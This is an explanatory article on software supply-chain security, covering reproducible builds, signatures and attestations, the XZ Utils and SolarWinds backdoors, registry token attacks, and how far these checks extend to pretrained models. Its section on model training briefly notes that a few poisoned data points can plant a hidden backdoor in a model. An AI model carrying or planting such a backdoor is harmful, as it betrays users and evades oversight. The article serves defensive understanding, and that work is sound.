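# Trusted software supply chains in critical systems, and how far they extend to pretrained machine-learning models

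## Why critical systems depend on code and models their makers did not write

A software supply chain is the path by which code reaches a running system. It includes the programmers who write the code, the machines that turn it into a usable program, the services that distribute it and the companies that put it into products. Few makers of medical devices, aircraft or security equipment write all of their own code. They get most of it ready-made and need some justification for relying on it. Engineers and regulators have developed several practices to provide that justification. Publishers sign their files and keep signed records of how they made them. Manufacturers list the components in a product and follow special rules for old software whose development nobody documented. Independent groups rebuild programs and compare the results. Many products now also include pretrained models, which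 one party trains and others reuse. These practices apply only partly to such models, mainly because an outsider usually cannot repeat the training.

### Critical systems and their dependencies

*Safety Critical*, a reference page from the engineers' professional association IEEE, defines a system as safety-critical if its failure could directly cause death, serious injury, significant property damage or major environmental harm. Infusion pumps and flight-control computers clearly meet this definition. Makers of such systems have to follow a stricter development process and produce evidence of reliability before anyone uses the product.

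Whether software is security-critical depends more on its position in a system than on whether it can directly cause physical harm. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines *critical software* to include programs that run with elevated privileges, have privileged access to networks, control access to data or industrial equipment, or perform a function critical to trust. It also includes any program that directly depends on such a component. NIST defines safety separately, as freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury or damage to property and the environment. A login service can therefore be security-critical even if its failure would hurt nobody.

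A dependency is a piece of software or a model that a system uses but its maker did not build. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF, 2023) says such third-party components make medical devices cheaper to develop and more reliable, and speed up innovation. But each dependency a developer chooses (a direct dependency) tends to bring in others that nobody on the project chose (indirect dependencies).

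Black Duck's *Open Source Security and Risk Analysis* (2026) reports that auditors found open-source code, which anyone may read and reuse, in 98% of the 947 commercial codebases they examined between November 2024 and October 2025. The average application had 1,180 open-source components, up from 911 a year earlier, and 64% of the components in a typical codebase were indirect dependencies. According to Black Duck's *The OSSRA report*, open source made up over 70% of the code in a typical application in 2025, up from 35% in 2015. Black Duck sells tools for managing open-source code. Much of its sample is ordinary business software, so 70% is not a good guess for a flight-control computer, and the company itself suggests that safety-critical industries add dependencies more carefully.

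Makers of critical systems still add many components they did not write. A scan of Apollo, an open-source software system for self-driving cars, found 1,532 components, of which 84 had known vulnerabilities, according to *Security Vulnerabilities in Software Supply Chain for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025). Not all of those 84 make the car vulnerable, since a product may never run the vulnerable part of a component.

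Small packages can borrow far more code than they contain. Samaana, Costa and colleagues (2024), in *Opportunities and Security Risks of Technical Leverage*, measured 14,042 releases of 142 popular libraries on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. Libraries with under 10,000 lines of their own code typically borrowed 2.5 times that amount from direct dependencies, and 7.7 times when one level of indirect dependencies was included. Larger libraries borrowed only about 3% through direct dependencies. Real chains go much deeper than one level, so a team could depend on a library it has never heard of. Log4j, a Java logging library, had a flaw that let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, point out that the library sometimes sat twelve levels down.

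Models are joining these lists of components. In Black Duck's survey research, 49% of organizations included open-source machine-learning models in the software they ship.

### The path from source to user, and where attackers intervene

Programmers write source code, which is text that other programmers can read. For many languages, a program called a compiler translates it into compiled code, the instructions that a processor runs. Compiled code takes great effort to read, so reviewers nearly always read the source code, although users run the compiled code.

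Typically, a developer adds source code to a shared repository. In the next step, the build, a build system fetches that code and its dependencies and produces an artifact, which is a released file or set of files. The developer then uploads the artifact to a package registry, where users download it.

Chaudhuri and colleagues distinguish between vulnerabilities and attacks on this path. A vulnerability is a flaw, often unintentional, in the software or one of its dependencies. An attack is a deliberate alteration of the software before it reaches the user. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), an industry specification for supply-chain security, gives a real example of an attack at nearly every point on the path.

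| Point on the path | What the attacker does | Example in SLSA |
|---|---|---|
| Producer | Publishes harmful software under a harmless description | SpySheriff, a supposed anti-spyware program |
| Writing and review | Uses legitimate access to add a harmful change | SushiSwap, where a contractor diverted cryptocurrency |
| Source repository | Breaks into the server that holds the code | PHP, which received two malicious changes |
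| Build inputs | Builds from something other than the stated source | The Great Suspender |
| Build system | Alters the program during the build | SolarWinds |
| Publication | Uploads a different file in place of the real one | Codecov, through leaked credentials |
| Distribution | Serves altered copies from a mirror site | A researcher's demonstration with package mirrors |
| Selection | Gives a harmful package a name close to a popular one | An imitation of browserify |

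The whole path repeats for every dependency, so a product with a thousand components has a thousand such paths behind it.

Reviewing source code cannot catch malicious code that is added during the build. In the SolarWinds attack, which came to light in 2020, intruders compromised the system that built a widely used network-management product. Their implant inserted malicious code during each build, so the code never appeared in the source repository. Customers installed the result as a routine update, which opened backdoors into thousands of companies and the US government.

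### Hashes and signatures

Nearly every defence uses two basic tools. One is the hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing any bit of the file changes the hash, and with a sound hash function it is impractical to construct a different file with the same hash. A user who has the correct hash from a reliable source can compare it with the hash of a downloaded file. If they match, the download is identical to the intended file. The source of the hash matters because an attacker who controls the download page can replace both the file and the hash published there.

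A digital signature ties a file to a key. The publisher holds a private key and distributes a matching public key. The publisher uses the private key to compute a signature over the file or its hash, and anyone with the public key can check it. A valid signature means that someone with the private key signed exactly this file. It does not by itself identify the signer, who may have stolen the key.

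Newer signing systems therefore link signatures to accounts and make the signatures public. In Sigstore, a widely used framework that *Sentry* (2025) adapts for machine-learning files, publishers prove their identity through an existing login service. Sigstore then records the identity and signature in a transparency log, a public, append-only record where anyone can detect later changes. Publishers who monitor the log can spot signatures under their identity that they did not make.

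### Four questions about one small package

Hashes and signatures are evidence about some things and not others. Four questions help to keep these apart:

- Integrity: are these exactly the bytes that the publisher released?
- Authorship: who released them?
- Derivation: did the declared process make them from the declared inputs?
- Fitness: does the component behave acceptably in this particular use?

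According to SLSA, an attacker who controlled an innocuous-looking dependency of the JavaScript package event-stream published a malicious version of that dependency without changing its public source code to match.

If a developer had downloaded that version and compared its hash with the registry's, the integrity check would have passed, because the malicious file was exactly what the attacker had released. A signature would not have helped much either, because the attacker controlled the package and could have signed the file with a valid key. The signature would have correctly shown the developer which account released the file.

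In this attack, the published file did not come from the public source. A trustworthy build record or an independent rebuild would have exposed the mismatch. SLSA's term for such a record is "provenance", meaning a signed statement of what an artifact was made from, how, and on which system.

Now suppose the attacker had put the malicious code into the public source and built the package honestly. The build record would be accurate and a rebuild would match, but the package would still steal from its users. Derivation evidence would tie the package to the public source, where a reviewer could find the malicious code, but someone would still have to review it. The SLSA specification states that its levels do not cover code quality or producers who are malicious from the start, and that a package's level does not extend to its dependencies.

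A component can also be unfit for its use with no attacker involved. A package that occasionally runs out of memory may be tolerable in a web page but unacceptable in an infusion pump, even though its bytes, author and build are the same in both. Conversely, a component may pass every test for a given use even though nobody knows who wrote it or how, as is common with older software in medical devices.

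### Training a model, compared with building a program

Chaudhuri and colleagues define a build as a step that turns input artifacts and some parameters into output artifacts. Training a model fits that definition. The main inputs are training code and a large body of data. The code first sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to random values. It then runs the model on a batch of data, measures the error, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats this many thousands of times. A random seed, the number that starts a random-number generator, influences the initial weights and the order of the data. The final weights are the output, and the developer uploads them to a model hub, the equivalent of a package registry.

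Software and machine-learning models can be attacked at almost the same points in their supply chains. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues draw the two chains side by side in *Machine learning models have a supply chain problem*, with the same lettered threats, replacing "build" with "train" and "package registry" with "model hub". Some of these attacks have already happened. Their accompanying paper, *Position* (2025), lists risks including a malicious replacement for a model, a vulnerable training framework and poisoned training data.

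Models are harder to inspect than ordinary programs. A reviewer can read a program's source and work out what most of it does. Reading a model's training code shows how the model learns but reveals little about what it learned, which depends heavily on data that may run to billions of documents. The weights are also hard to interpret. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, argues that the only available audit is therefore to check that the claimed inputs produce the claimed output. That may be too strong, since people can also test a model's behaviour, but tests cover only the situations that someone thought to try. Knowing how a model was made therefore matters more than knowing how an ordinary program was made.

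A model's origin is harder to establish than a program's. For a program, the best evidence is a reproducible build, which anyone can repeat from the same source to get a bit-for-bit identical result. To reproduce a model this way, an outsider would need the code, the data, the settings and seeds, the exact software versions and, usually, matching hardware. Hatta stresses that no subset of these is enough.

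### Three obstacles to repeating a training run

Developers of pretrained models often withhold the training data. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) sorts existing models into three tiers. Users of closed models such as Claude or Gemini can only send requests to them. Developers of open-weight models such as Qwen, Kimi and DeepSeek publish the weights but keep some or all of the data and methods private. Only fully open-source models, such as OLMo, Apertus and Pythia, come with their data and training recipe.

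Developers may have reasons besides secrecy to withhold training data, which may contain personal information or copyrighted work. Hatta notes that some laws let developers collect text for analysis but not redistribute it. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI allows developers to withhold such data if they provide enough information about it for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. That information may be enough for someone who wants a similar model, but it does not let anyone check where a particular model's weights came from.

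Retraining a large model just to check somebody else's work is also too expensive for nearly everyone. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) cites training runs for language models with seven billion weights that each took about 15,000 hours of computing on A100s, a type of data-centre processor, which would be about 20 months on a single processor. The largest models have over a hundred times as many weights. Rebuilding a small software package, by contrast, can take minutes on a laptop, so volunteers can do it routinely.

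Even if a developer published a model's training data and someone could pay to repeat the training, the resulting weights would differ slightly between machines. This is because computers round the results of most calculations, and different processors add up long sums in different orders. Donaghy and colleagues distinguish determinism from reproducibility, which people often confuse. A deterministic computation gives the same result every time on the same machine and software, while a reproducible one gives the same result, bit for bit, on different kinds of hardware. Common machine-learning frameworks offer a setting that makes computations deterministic but not reproducible.

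These differences can grow. Chang and colleagues repeated the training of a one-billion-weight model twice, using the original code, data, seed and starting weights. After identical further training, the new models behaved measurably differently from the original and from each other.

This makes a developer's claims hard to check. If honest repetitions differ, a mismatch is not evidence of dishonesty. But a check that tolerates small differences cannot prove honesty, because it could miss a few altered data points. Donaghy and colleagues point out that a few can be enough to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present.

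## The XZ Utils backdoor and Debian's reproducible builds

Two builds of an ordinary program can match bit for bit if nobody has tampered with them, so a mismatch is worth investigating. Debian, a volunteer project whose free operating system is the basis of Ubuntu and many others, has worked for over a decade to make its packages reproducible. In early 2024 it nevertheless shipped a backdoored version of XZ Utils, a small compression library, to users of its development versions. Whether a rebuild would have caught the backdoor depends on which copy of the source code the rebuilder used.

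### How the attacker became a maintainer

Lasse Collin and others designed the XZ format between 2005 and 2008. Linux distributions, which assemble thousands of programs into a complete operating system, came to use it widely. Collin maintained the library mostly alone and unpaid. In *Wolves in the Repository*, Przymus and Durieux (2025) think this helped attract the attackers. The project had little traffic, yet systemd, the program that starts and supervises services on most Linux systems, depended on the library.

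*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Russ Cox, 2024) dates the start of the attack to 29 October 2021, when someone using the name "Jia Tan" sent a harmless patch to the project's mailing list. A second patch, a month later, fixed an apparent problem with reproducible builds, and more useful patches followed. From April 2022, accounts named Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens complained that the project moved too slowly and pressed Collin to hand it over. Collin replied that XZ was an unpaid hobby project and that Jia Tan might take a bigger role. Cox thinks the attacker probably invented these people, because many of their email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data.

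By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the public repository directly, and in March 2023 they built their first release. Przymus and Durieux examined 1,020 code changes and 307 mailing-list messages and found that the attacker mostly wrote code in 2022 and mostly did maintenance in 2023, such as handling translations, the automated tests and the build system. This looked generous, but it also gave the attacker control. For example, Jia Tan changed the settings of OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that looks for bugs in open-source software, so that its reports about XZ went to Jia Tan.

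### A release archive that did not match the repository

Many open-source projects publish their source code in a public repository, along with the history of every change. For each version, the maintainer also packs a release archive, or tarball, which distributions download and build from. The two often differ for innocent reasons, because maintainers add generated files (such as scripts that adapt the build to each computer) and copies of other projects' code. Josefsson (2025), in *Verified Reproducible Tarballs*, says that there are many of these files and that auditing them across a whole distribution is tedious.

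The attacker split the backdoor between the repository and the release archive. On 23 February 2024 Jia Tan added disguised code to the repository, inside files that supposedly tested how the library handled compressed data. Compression libraries often include odd or damaged test files, which nobody expects to be able to read. The next day Jia Tan published version 5.6.0, whose release archive contained an altered build script that was not in the repository. During a build, the script extracted the disguised code and put it into the compiled library.

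Collin, who posts as Larhzu, confirms in *xz backdoor* that Jia Tan created and signed the bad archives. He adds that the test files are harmless without the trigger code, which never entered the repository.

The script did nothing in most builds. Freund (2024), the engineer who discovered the backdoor, reports in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that the script first checked whether the build was for Linux on ordinary 64-bit PC processors and was producing a package for Debian or the Red Hat family of distributions. Freund suspects that the packaging check was meant to hinder investigators.

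Once installed, the hidden code attacked OpenSSH, the standard program for logging in to remote servers. OpenSSH does not itself use XZ, but Debian, Fedora and several other distributions modify it to notify systemd when it starts, and the systemd library they used for this also loaded XZ's library. The hidden code let anyone with the attacker's private key run commands on the server without logging in.

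### Discovery and exposure

Freund, who develops the PostgreSQL database at Microsoft, found the backdoor while investigating slow logins, not while auditing XZ. Logins on machines running Debian's development version used too much processor time, and a failed login took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. Valgrind, a tool that looks for memory errors, also reported problems. Freund first blamed Debian's packaging and then found the altered script in the original archive. He told Debian and other distributions privately on 28 March 2024 and published his findings the next day.

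The attacker had been running out of time. On 29 February a developer had proposed that systemd's library stop loading XZ, a change that would apparently have defeated the attack. The systemd project accepted the change on 5 March. Around then, testers of Red Hat's distributions began to see Valgrind errors. On 9 March Jia Tan released version 5.6.1, with revised hidden files meant to stop the errors, and urged distributions to adopt the new versions.

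The backdoored versions entered Debian's "unstable" branch on 26 February and its "testing" branch on 5 March. Red Hat found them in Fedora Rawhide and the Fedora 40 beta. These are all development or pre-release versions, so most production servers never received the backdoor. Arch, Gentoo and NixOS do not modify OpenSSH the way the attack required. Przymus and Durieux believe the attacker was aiming for a Red Hat release due at the end of April, which would have reached far more important machines.

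### Why builds differ, and how developers make them repeatable

In *reproduce.debian.net* (2026), a talk to Debian developers, Holger Levsen explained that builds of the same source mostly differ for mundane reasons. Levsen, who has worked on reproducible builds since 2014, puts timestamps first, then build paths, then "all the rest".

*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026), which is mainly about rebuilding model files, explains that developers can deal with a difference in two ways. They can normalise it, so that every machine produces the same output, or record the conditions so that a rebuilder can recreate them.

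| Cause | Why the output differs | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | A tool writes the current time into the file | Tools take a fixed time from a shared setting, SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH |
| Build paths | The compiler stores the name of the folder it worked in | The compiler substitutes fixed text, or the rebuilder uses the same folder |
| File order | Disks list files in different orders, and a tool packs them as listed | The build sorts the list first |
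| Language and time zone | Sorting rules and date formats follow the machine's settings | The build fixes those settings |
| Tool versions | A newer compiler generates different instructions | The builder records the versions, and the rebuilder installs the same ones |

Some causes of differences between builds are harder to guess. According to the Reproducible Builds project's February report (2026), the sound files in GNOME Clocks, a desktop clock program, began to get different serial numbers in different builds, and a developer fixed this by switching to another audio converter. Developers look for such problems with diffoscope, a program that unpacks two files and shows where they differ. Another tool, disorderfs, deliberately makes the file system behave inconsistently to expose hidden dependence on file order.

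Debian records build details in .buildinfo files, which its developers designed in 2014. When one of Debian's machines builds a package, it writes a file that identifies the source, gives hashes of the resulting packages and lists the exact version of every package in the build environment. A rebuilder can then tell which compiler version to install, even years later.

A program called rebuilderd automates the check. For each package that Debian distributes, it reads the .buildinfo file, sets up the recorded environment, builds the package again and compares the result with the distributed file. Anyone can run it. Levsen counted five or six installations for Debian, about five for Arch and one for Fedora, and asked for more so that users would not have to rely on his alone. If several unrelated groups get the same hash, an attacker would have to corrupt all of them to hide a tampered build.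 Users cannot yet compare the groups' results through a transparency log, which Levsen listed as future work.

### Debian's 2026 rule and its current rates

In May 2026 Debian turned reproducibility from a recommendation into a requirement. Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team*, on behalf of the team that manages Debian's releases, that Debian "must ship reproducible packages". New packages that cannot be reproduced can no longer move into testing, the staging area for the next stable release. The same applies to updates to packages that used to be reproducible and no longer are.

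The rule lets packages that were never reproducible stay for now, and maintainers can ask for exceptions. The next release, Debian 14 ("forky"), will therefore probably still contain some packages that nobody can reproduce. Levsen suggested a target of zero such packages for the release after that, and argued that reaching 100% reproducibility is a political decision rather than a technical problem.

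Debian's published reproducibility rates come from two different tests. In the stress test, a machine builds a package twice under deliberately varied conditions and checks whether the results differ. This test is the source of Liu and Tsai's figure of over 96% for bookworm, Debian's 2023 release, on amd64 (ordinary 64-bit PC processors). Levsen's slides give the figure as 96.9%. By mid-2026, Reproducible Builds reported 95.4% for forky on amd64.

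The new rule relies instead on rebuilds of the packages that Debian distributes. Some developers call this test easy, since the rebuilder copies the original conditions instead of varying them. Gevers replied that users care about whether anyone can reproduce the files they run, which this test checks. In its May report, Reproducible Builds (2026) adds that only this kind of test can reveal a compromised build machine. A stress test compares two fresh builds with each other, not with the file that users download.

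On 9 May 2026, 97.2% of forky's amd64 packages passed the rebuild test, as did 98.3% of its packages that run on any processor. For trixie, the 2025 release, the amd64 figure was 95.6%. The rate for trixie's security updates was lower, at 82.7%. That group is small, with only 15 failing source packages, but administrators tend to install security updates quickly and without much checking.

Few other software collections do this well. The July report of Reproducible Builds (2026) describes a study by Jens Dietrich and colleagues of 12,180 popular releases from PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. Two automated rebuilding tools produced byte-identical files only 15.4% and 19.1% of the time. A looser comparison, which ignores demonstrably harmless differences, accepted 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds that started from equivalent source. The looser test is more practical, but users then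 have to trust the comparison tool to identify harmless differences correctly.

Software can also stop being reproducible over time. The same report covers a study in which Denise Nanni and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source Android apps, had previously confirmed as reproducible. They could still build 83% of them, and 94% of those builds matched the originals, so about 78% of the total were still reproducible. Missing dependencies caused most of the failures. A manufacturer that has to support a medical device for fifteen years would therefore need to keep copies of the build tools and dependencies as well as the source.

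### What a rebuild would have shown about XZ

Debian built XZ from the release archive. A rebuilder who followed the .buildinfo file would have started from the same archive, run the same altered script, and almost certainly produced the same backdoored library, with matching hashes. The files were exactly what the project had released, and a genuine maintainer had signed the archive. Even a signed build record would have been accurate, since it would have named the archive as the input.

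A rebuild from the repository would have produced a clean library, because without the altered script the disguised code would have stayed in the test files. Comparing that library with Debian's version would have revealed extra code that did not come from the public source.

Malka (2025), in *How NixOS could have detected the XZ supply-chain attack*, proposes a check of this kind and argues that it could have detected the compromise mechanically. The distribution would rebuild a suspect package from an independently obtained archive and check whether the results match. However, Freund found that the script acted only when the build was producing a Debian or Red Hat package. An ordinary NixOS build would have produced a clean library from either archive, so the comparison would probably have passed. Catching this attack would have required making the comparison in a Debian or Red Hat package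 build.

Comparing the archives themselves avoids that problem, since the altered script was there whether or not it ran. But archives that nobody has tampered with also differ from their repositories. Yan Li and colleagues, whose work also appears in the July report of Reproducible Builds, tried to match 2,984 popular Python packages to the repository versions they came from. Version labels seemed to work for 85% of them. Auditing the rest would have meant going through over 10.3 million recorded changes. Their tool, VCAligner, which matches files by content, cut this to under 65,000, which is still a lot for volunteers to read.

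Maintainers can remove most of this noise by making the release archive reproducible too. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, publish the exact second of each release, as Reproducible Builds (2024) reported. Anyone can use that timestamp to regenerate the archive from the repository and compare hashes. If XZ's archives had worked this way, the altered script would have made the hashes differ. Arch Linux took a simpler route and switched to building XZ from the repository on the day Freund alerted the distributions.

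A hostile maintainer could respond by putting everything in the repository. Developers of OpenWrt, a Linux distribution for routers, argued about this in *Conclusions from CVE-2024-3094 (libxz disaster)*. One said that nothing is safe when the original project is hostile. Another replied that building from the repository at least ensures that the changes in the package are the ones the packager has seen. The reply seems right, but how much this helps depends on how carefully people read the changes. On 28 February 2024, Jia Tan added a subtle typo to XZ's public repository that disabled XZ's use of Landlock, a Linux feature for restricting what a program can do. Collin is recorded as the committer, and Cox thinks Collin probably missed the typo.

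Reproducible builds did help after the backdoor was discovered. Debian's build machines may have run the backdoored XZ, so they could in principle have tampered with other packages. Debian stopped its builds on 30 March to reinstall the machines. That day Cascadian (2024), in *Reproducible Builds for recent Debian security updates*, reported rebuilding recent security updates for bookworm. Every package tested by then matched Debian's copy bit for bit. Rebuilding suited this problem well because people trusted the packages' source code and doubted only the build machines. Cascadian warned, however, that the rebuilding machine might also have run the backdoored XZ at some point.

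### Thompson's compiler attack

Cascadian's caveat applies to rebuilding in general. If the original builder and every rebuilder use the same corrupted tool, their results will match but all be wrong. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described an extreme case in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, and credited the idea to an earlier Air Force security review.

Programmers often write a compiler in the language that it compiles, and then use the existing version to compile the next one. Thompson's attack exploits this in three steps:

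1. The attacker changes the compiler's source so that, whenever it compiles the Unix login program, it adds a secret password.
2. The attacker adds another change, so that whenever the compiler compiles a compiler, it inserts both changes into the result.
3. The attacker compiles this source once, installs the resulting compiler and restores the original, clean source.

From then on, the infected compiler produces another infected compiler, even from clean source. Someone who reads the source of the login program or the compiler will find nothing wrong. Ordinary rebuilding does not help either, because Debian's .buildinfo files specify the same compiler version that the original builder used, so an infected compiler would infect all of the rebuilds in the same way.

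The XZ attacker did not get this far. But Cox notes that nine days before the public disclosure, Collin had proposed listing Jia Tan as a maintainer of the XZ code in the Linux kernel, which would have brought the attacker closer.

### Wheeler's answer: diverse double-compiling

David A. Wheeler, a computer scientist who specialises in software security, published a way to detect Thompson's attack in 2005 and developed it in his 2009 doctoral dissertation. The method, diverse double-compiling, requires a second compiler with a different origin. Call the suspect compiler A, its source code S and the second compiler T. In the simple case, where A is supposed to be the result of compiling S with an earlier copy of itself, the test goes like this:

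1. Compile S with T. Call the result B.
2. Compile S again, this time with B. Call the result C.
3. Compare C with A, bit for bit.

B will differ from A because T translates source code into different instructions. But B is still a translation of S, so it should behave as S specifies and produce the same output as an untampered A when given the same input. When B compiles S, the result, C, should therefore be identical to A. If A contains hidden code that is not in S, C will lack that code and will not match A.

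Wheeler gave a formal proof and tried the method on four compilers. One was GCC, the large compiler that builds most of Debian, and another was a small Lisp compiler that contained a deliberate attack of Thompson's kind. The method confirmed that GCC matched its source and exposed the corrupted Lisp compiler.

The proof assumes that T contains no hidden code that affects how it compiles S, whether from the same attack or another one. T can be slow, and it can even have backdoors aimed at other programs. This is a much weaker assumption than that T is entirely trustworthy. A sceptic can also repeat the test with several unrelated compilers, and to escape detection an attacker would have to have corrupted all of them in compatible ways.

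T also has to compile S correctly, which rules out many candidates when S is as large as GCC. The method depends on reproducible builds because the compiler under test has to produce the same output each time. The computer that runs the test must not be compromised, and, as with any rebuild, someone still has to read S.

Later work tries to make the second compiler easier to trust. Laurent Huberdeau's master's thesis, which Reproducible Builds covered in its February report, presents pnut, a C compiler that can build itself using only human-readable source files and any standard Unix shell. Many independently written shells exist, so an attacker would find it hard to corrupt them all.

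## Signed build records and the attacks on package registries

Few users will rebuild every package they depend on. Checking a provenance attestation, which is a signed record of how a package was built, takes less work, but users then have to trust the build system that signed it. In May 2026 attackers hijacked one project's build process and published malicious packages with valid attestations.

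Package registries need signed build records more than Debian does, because Debian builds packages on its own machines and keeps records of how it built them. On npm and PyPI, maintainers build packages wherever they like and upload the finished files. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the registry therefore has no authoritative record of how they were built. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) reports that npm introduced attestations in 2023 and PyPI followed in 2024.

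### What an attestation contains

Both registries use a format from in-toto, an open-source project for documenting the steps of a software supply chain. An in-toto statement has a subject, which lists one or more files with their hashes, and a predicate, which contains claims about those files. A label identifies the kind of claims. Provenance attestations describe the build, while other attestations contain test results or vulnerability scans. A signed envelope surrounds the statement. Its signature covers the statement's exact bytes and a content-type label, so nobody can pass off one kind of document as another.

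The table below describes the attestation for version 1.161.9 of @tanstack/history, part of a popular family of JavaScript libraries. An attacker published this version, but SLSA (2026) reports that its attestation was indistinguishable from a legitimate one. The build ran on GitHub Actions, a service that runs scripts, called workflows, on GitHub's machines.

| Field | What it identifies | Value |
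|---|---|---|
| Subject name | The package and version | @tanstack/history 1.161.9 |
| Subject digest | The published archive | Its hash |
| Predicate type | The kind of claims that follow | SLSA provenance |
| Builder | The system that ran the build | github.com/actions/runner/github-hosted |
| Repository | Where the source code is | TanStack/router |
| Workflow | The script that ran | release.yml |
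| Ref | The branch or tag of the source | refs/heads/main |
| Source commit | The exact version of the source | The commit that started the run |
| Invocation | The particular run | 25613093674 |

If a downloaded archive's hash matches the one in the statement's subject field, the archive is the file the statement describes, and its integrity is confirmed. The builder field and those below it are evidence of how the file was derived. No field covers whether the file is fit for use, and authorship depends on who signed the envelope.

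### Short-lived keys and the public log

Traditional signing keys last for years, which gives attackers plenty of time to steal them. Sigstore uses a new key for each signature. When a GitHub workflow publishes a package, the signing goes like this:

1. GitHub gives the workflow a token, a short signed message that identifies the repository, the workflow file and the branch or tag.
2. The workflow creates a new pair of keys and sends the public key, together with the token, to Sigstore's certificate authority.
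3. The authority checks the token and issues a certificate that links the public key to the workflow's identity. The certificate expires after ten minutes.
4. The workflow signs the statement and discards the private key.
5. Sigstore's transparency log records the signature and the certificate, and returns a timestamped proof.

The signer is therefore a workflow rather than a person. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives the example of undici, a JavaScript networking library whose certificate names the repository nodejs/undici, the workflow release.yml and the branch main. Someone who checks the signature a year later will find that the certificate has expired, but the log's timestamp shows that the signature was made during the ten minutes when the certificate was valid.

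The log is a tree of hashes. The operator hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. Changing any entry would change the root. To prove that the log contains an entry, the operator supplies one neighbouring hash from each level of the tree, and the user recomputes the root from the entry and these hashes. A log with n entries has about log₂ n levels, so a proof in a log of a billion entries needs about 30 hashes. A similar proof shows that today's log still contains all of yesterday's log, unaltered. These proofs don't stop an attacker from adding a signature, so publishers still have to watch the log.

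A developer can check the packages in a JavaScript project by running `npm audit signatures`. For each package with an attestation, the command compares the hash with the installed version and checks the signature, the certificate and the log's proof. It reports an error if an attestation is invalid, but not if a package has none. It also can't check whether a package came from the repository the developer expected. GitHub's command, `gh attestation verify`, checks for the identity that the user specifies, which is a much stronger test if the user knows the correct identity.

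### SolarWinds and the SLSA build levels

Checking signatures did not help SolarWinds' customers in 2020, because the company had signed backdoored software with its own key. When its build server began to compile Orion, a network-management product, the intruders' implant replaced one source file with a backdoored version, then restored the original after the compiler finished. SolarWinds estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed an affected version.

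SLSA, whose first draft appeared in mid-2021, rates how well a build system protects against such tampering. The current version is 1.2, and SLSA's *Build* page sets out four levels.

| Level | What it requires | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| L1 | A record of how the package was built, possibly incomplete or unsigned | Mistakes, such as building from the wrong commit |
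| L2 | A hosted build platform that generates and signs the record; users check that it is authentic | Tampering after the build |
| L3 | A hardened platform, where builds cannot influence each other and build steps cannot reach the signing secrets | Tampering during the build |

A record at L1 or L2 would probably have pointed to Orion's clean source code even though the update contained a backdoor. L3 would have made the attack harder, because an implant that got in through one build could not have stayed to corrupt the next. But L3 assumes that the platform has not been compromised, and intruders with full control of it could still have signed a false record. An independent rebuild on another company's machines would have exposed the difference if Orion's build was reproducible.

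SLSA describes the step from L2 to L3 as a shift in users' trust from every developer who can influence the build to the platform. To reach L3 on GitHub, developers currently have to call a shared workflow instead of writing their own, so users end up trusting whoever controls that shared workflow.

### Attacks with stolen tokens

Most registry attacks of 2025 and early 2026 bypassed the build system. Maintainers who publish by hand either log in to the registry or use an API token, a password for programs. An attacker who steals the login credentials or the token can upload anything under the maintainer's name.

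The Shai-Hulud worm spread automatically through npm packages. Snyk, a security company, dates its first wave to 14–16 September 2025 and counts over 500 infected packages. When someone installed an infected package, the worm searched their computer for passwords and tokens. If it found an npm token, it used the token to publish infected versions of the victim's packages. A second wave in November infected 492 packages, which together had 132 million downloads a month.

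@ctrl/tinycolor, a small library for handling colours, was one of the packages compromised in the first wave. Santos-Grueiro found that none of its earlier releases had an attestation, so users could not have distinguished the malicious versions by their lack of one.

LiteLLM is a Python package that connects programs to many language models. Machines that run it often hold credentials for the services that provide those models, which makes it a good target. An attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, a widely used security scanner. According to BoostSecurity Labs' *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, attackers released a poisoned version of Trivy on 19 March 2026, and researchers traced a connection from it to LiteLLM's build pipeline. The pipeline exposed a PyPI token, which the attackers used on 24 March to publish two versions of LiteLLM that stole credentials from any machine that installed them.

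PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) records over 119,000 downloads of those versions. The first user report arrived after 1 hour 19 minutes, and PyPI blocked the package after 2 hours 32 minutes. LiteLLM's maintainers put the exposure at about 40 minutes, but PyPI's figure seems more reliable because PyPI blocked the package itself and gives a timeline. PyPI also estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the newest version. The other users had fixed a version in advance, so the attack did not affect them.

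LiteLLM has since switched to trusted publishing, in which the registry accepts uploads from a particular workflow without a long-lived token. PyPI argues that the resulting attestations help users notice a release that did not come from the usual workflow, but this only works if the project publishes them consistently. Santos-Grueiro counted 56 harmless LiteLLM releases that lacked the new attestations within 90 days of the attack, so a user who required them would have rejected all 56.

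On 31 March 2026, an attacker took over the npm account of the lead maintainer of axios, a popular JavaScript library for web requests, and published two malicious versions without attestations. The missing attestations should have made the attack easier to spot, because the developers had already used trusted publishing. However, the maintainers' own version 0.30.3 also lacked an attestation and came from the same account as the attacker's version 0.30.4. The registry's public records for these two versions differed only in the account's email address, which the attacker had changed.

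### Who checks for missing attestations

Since November 2025, users of pnpm, an alternative program for installing npm packages, have been able to turn on a setting that refuses a release with weaker evidence than an earlier one. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub repositories with the setting turned on. That is a small number for a registry of npm's size, although the search excluded private projects.

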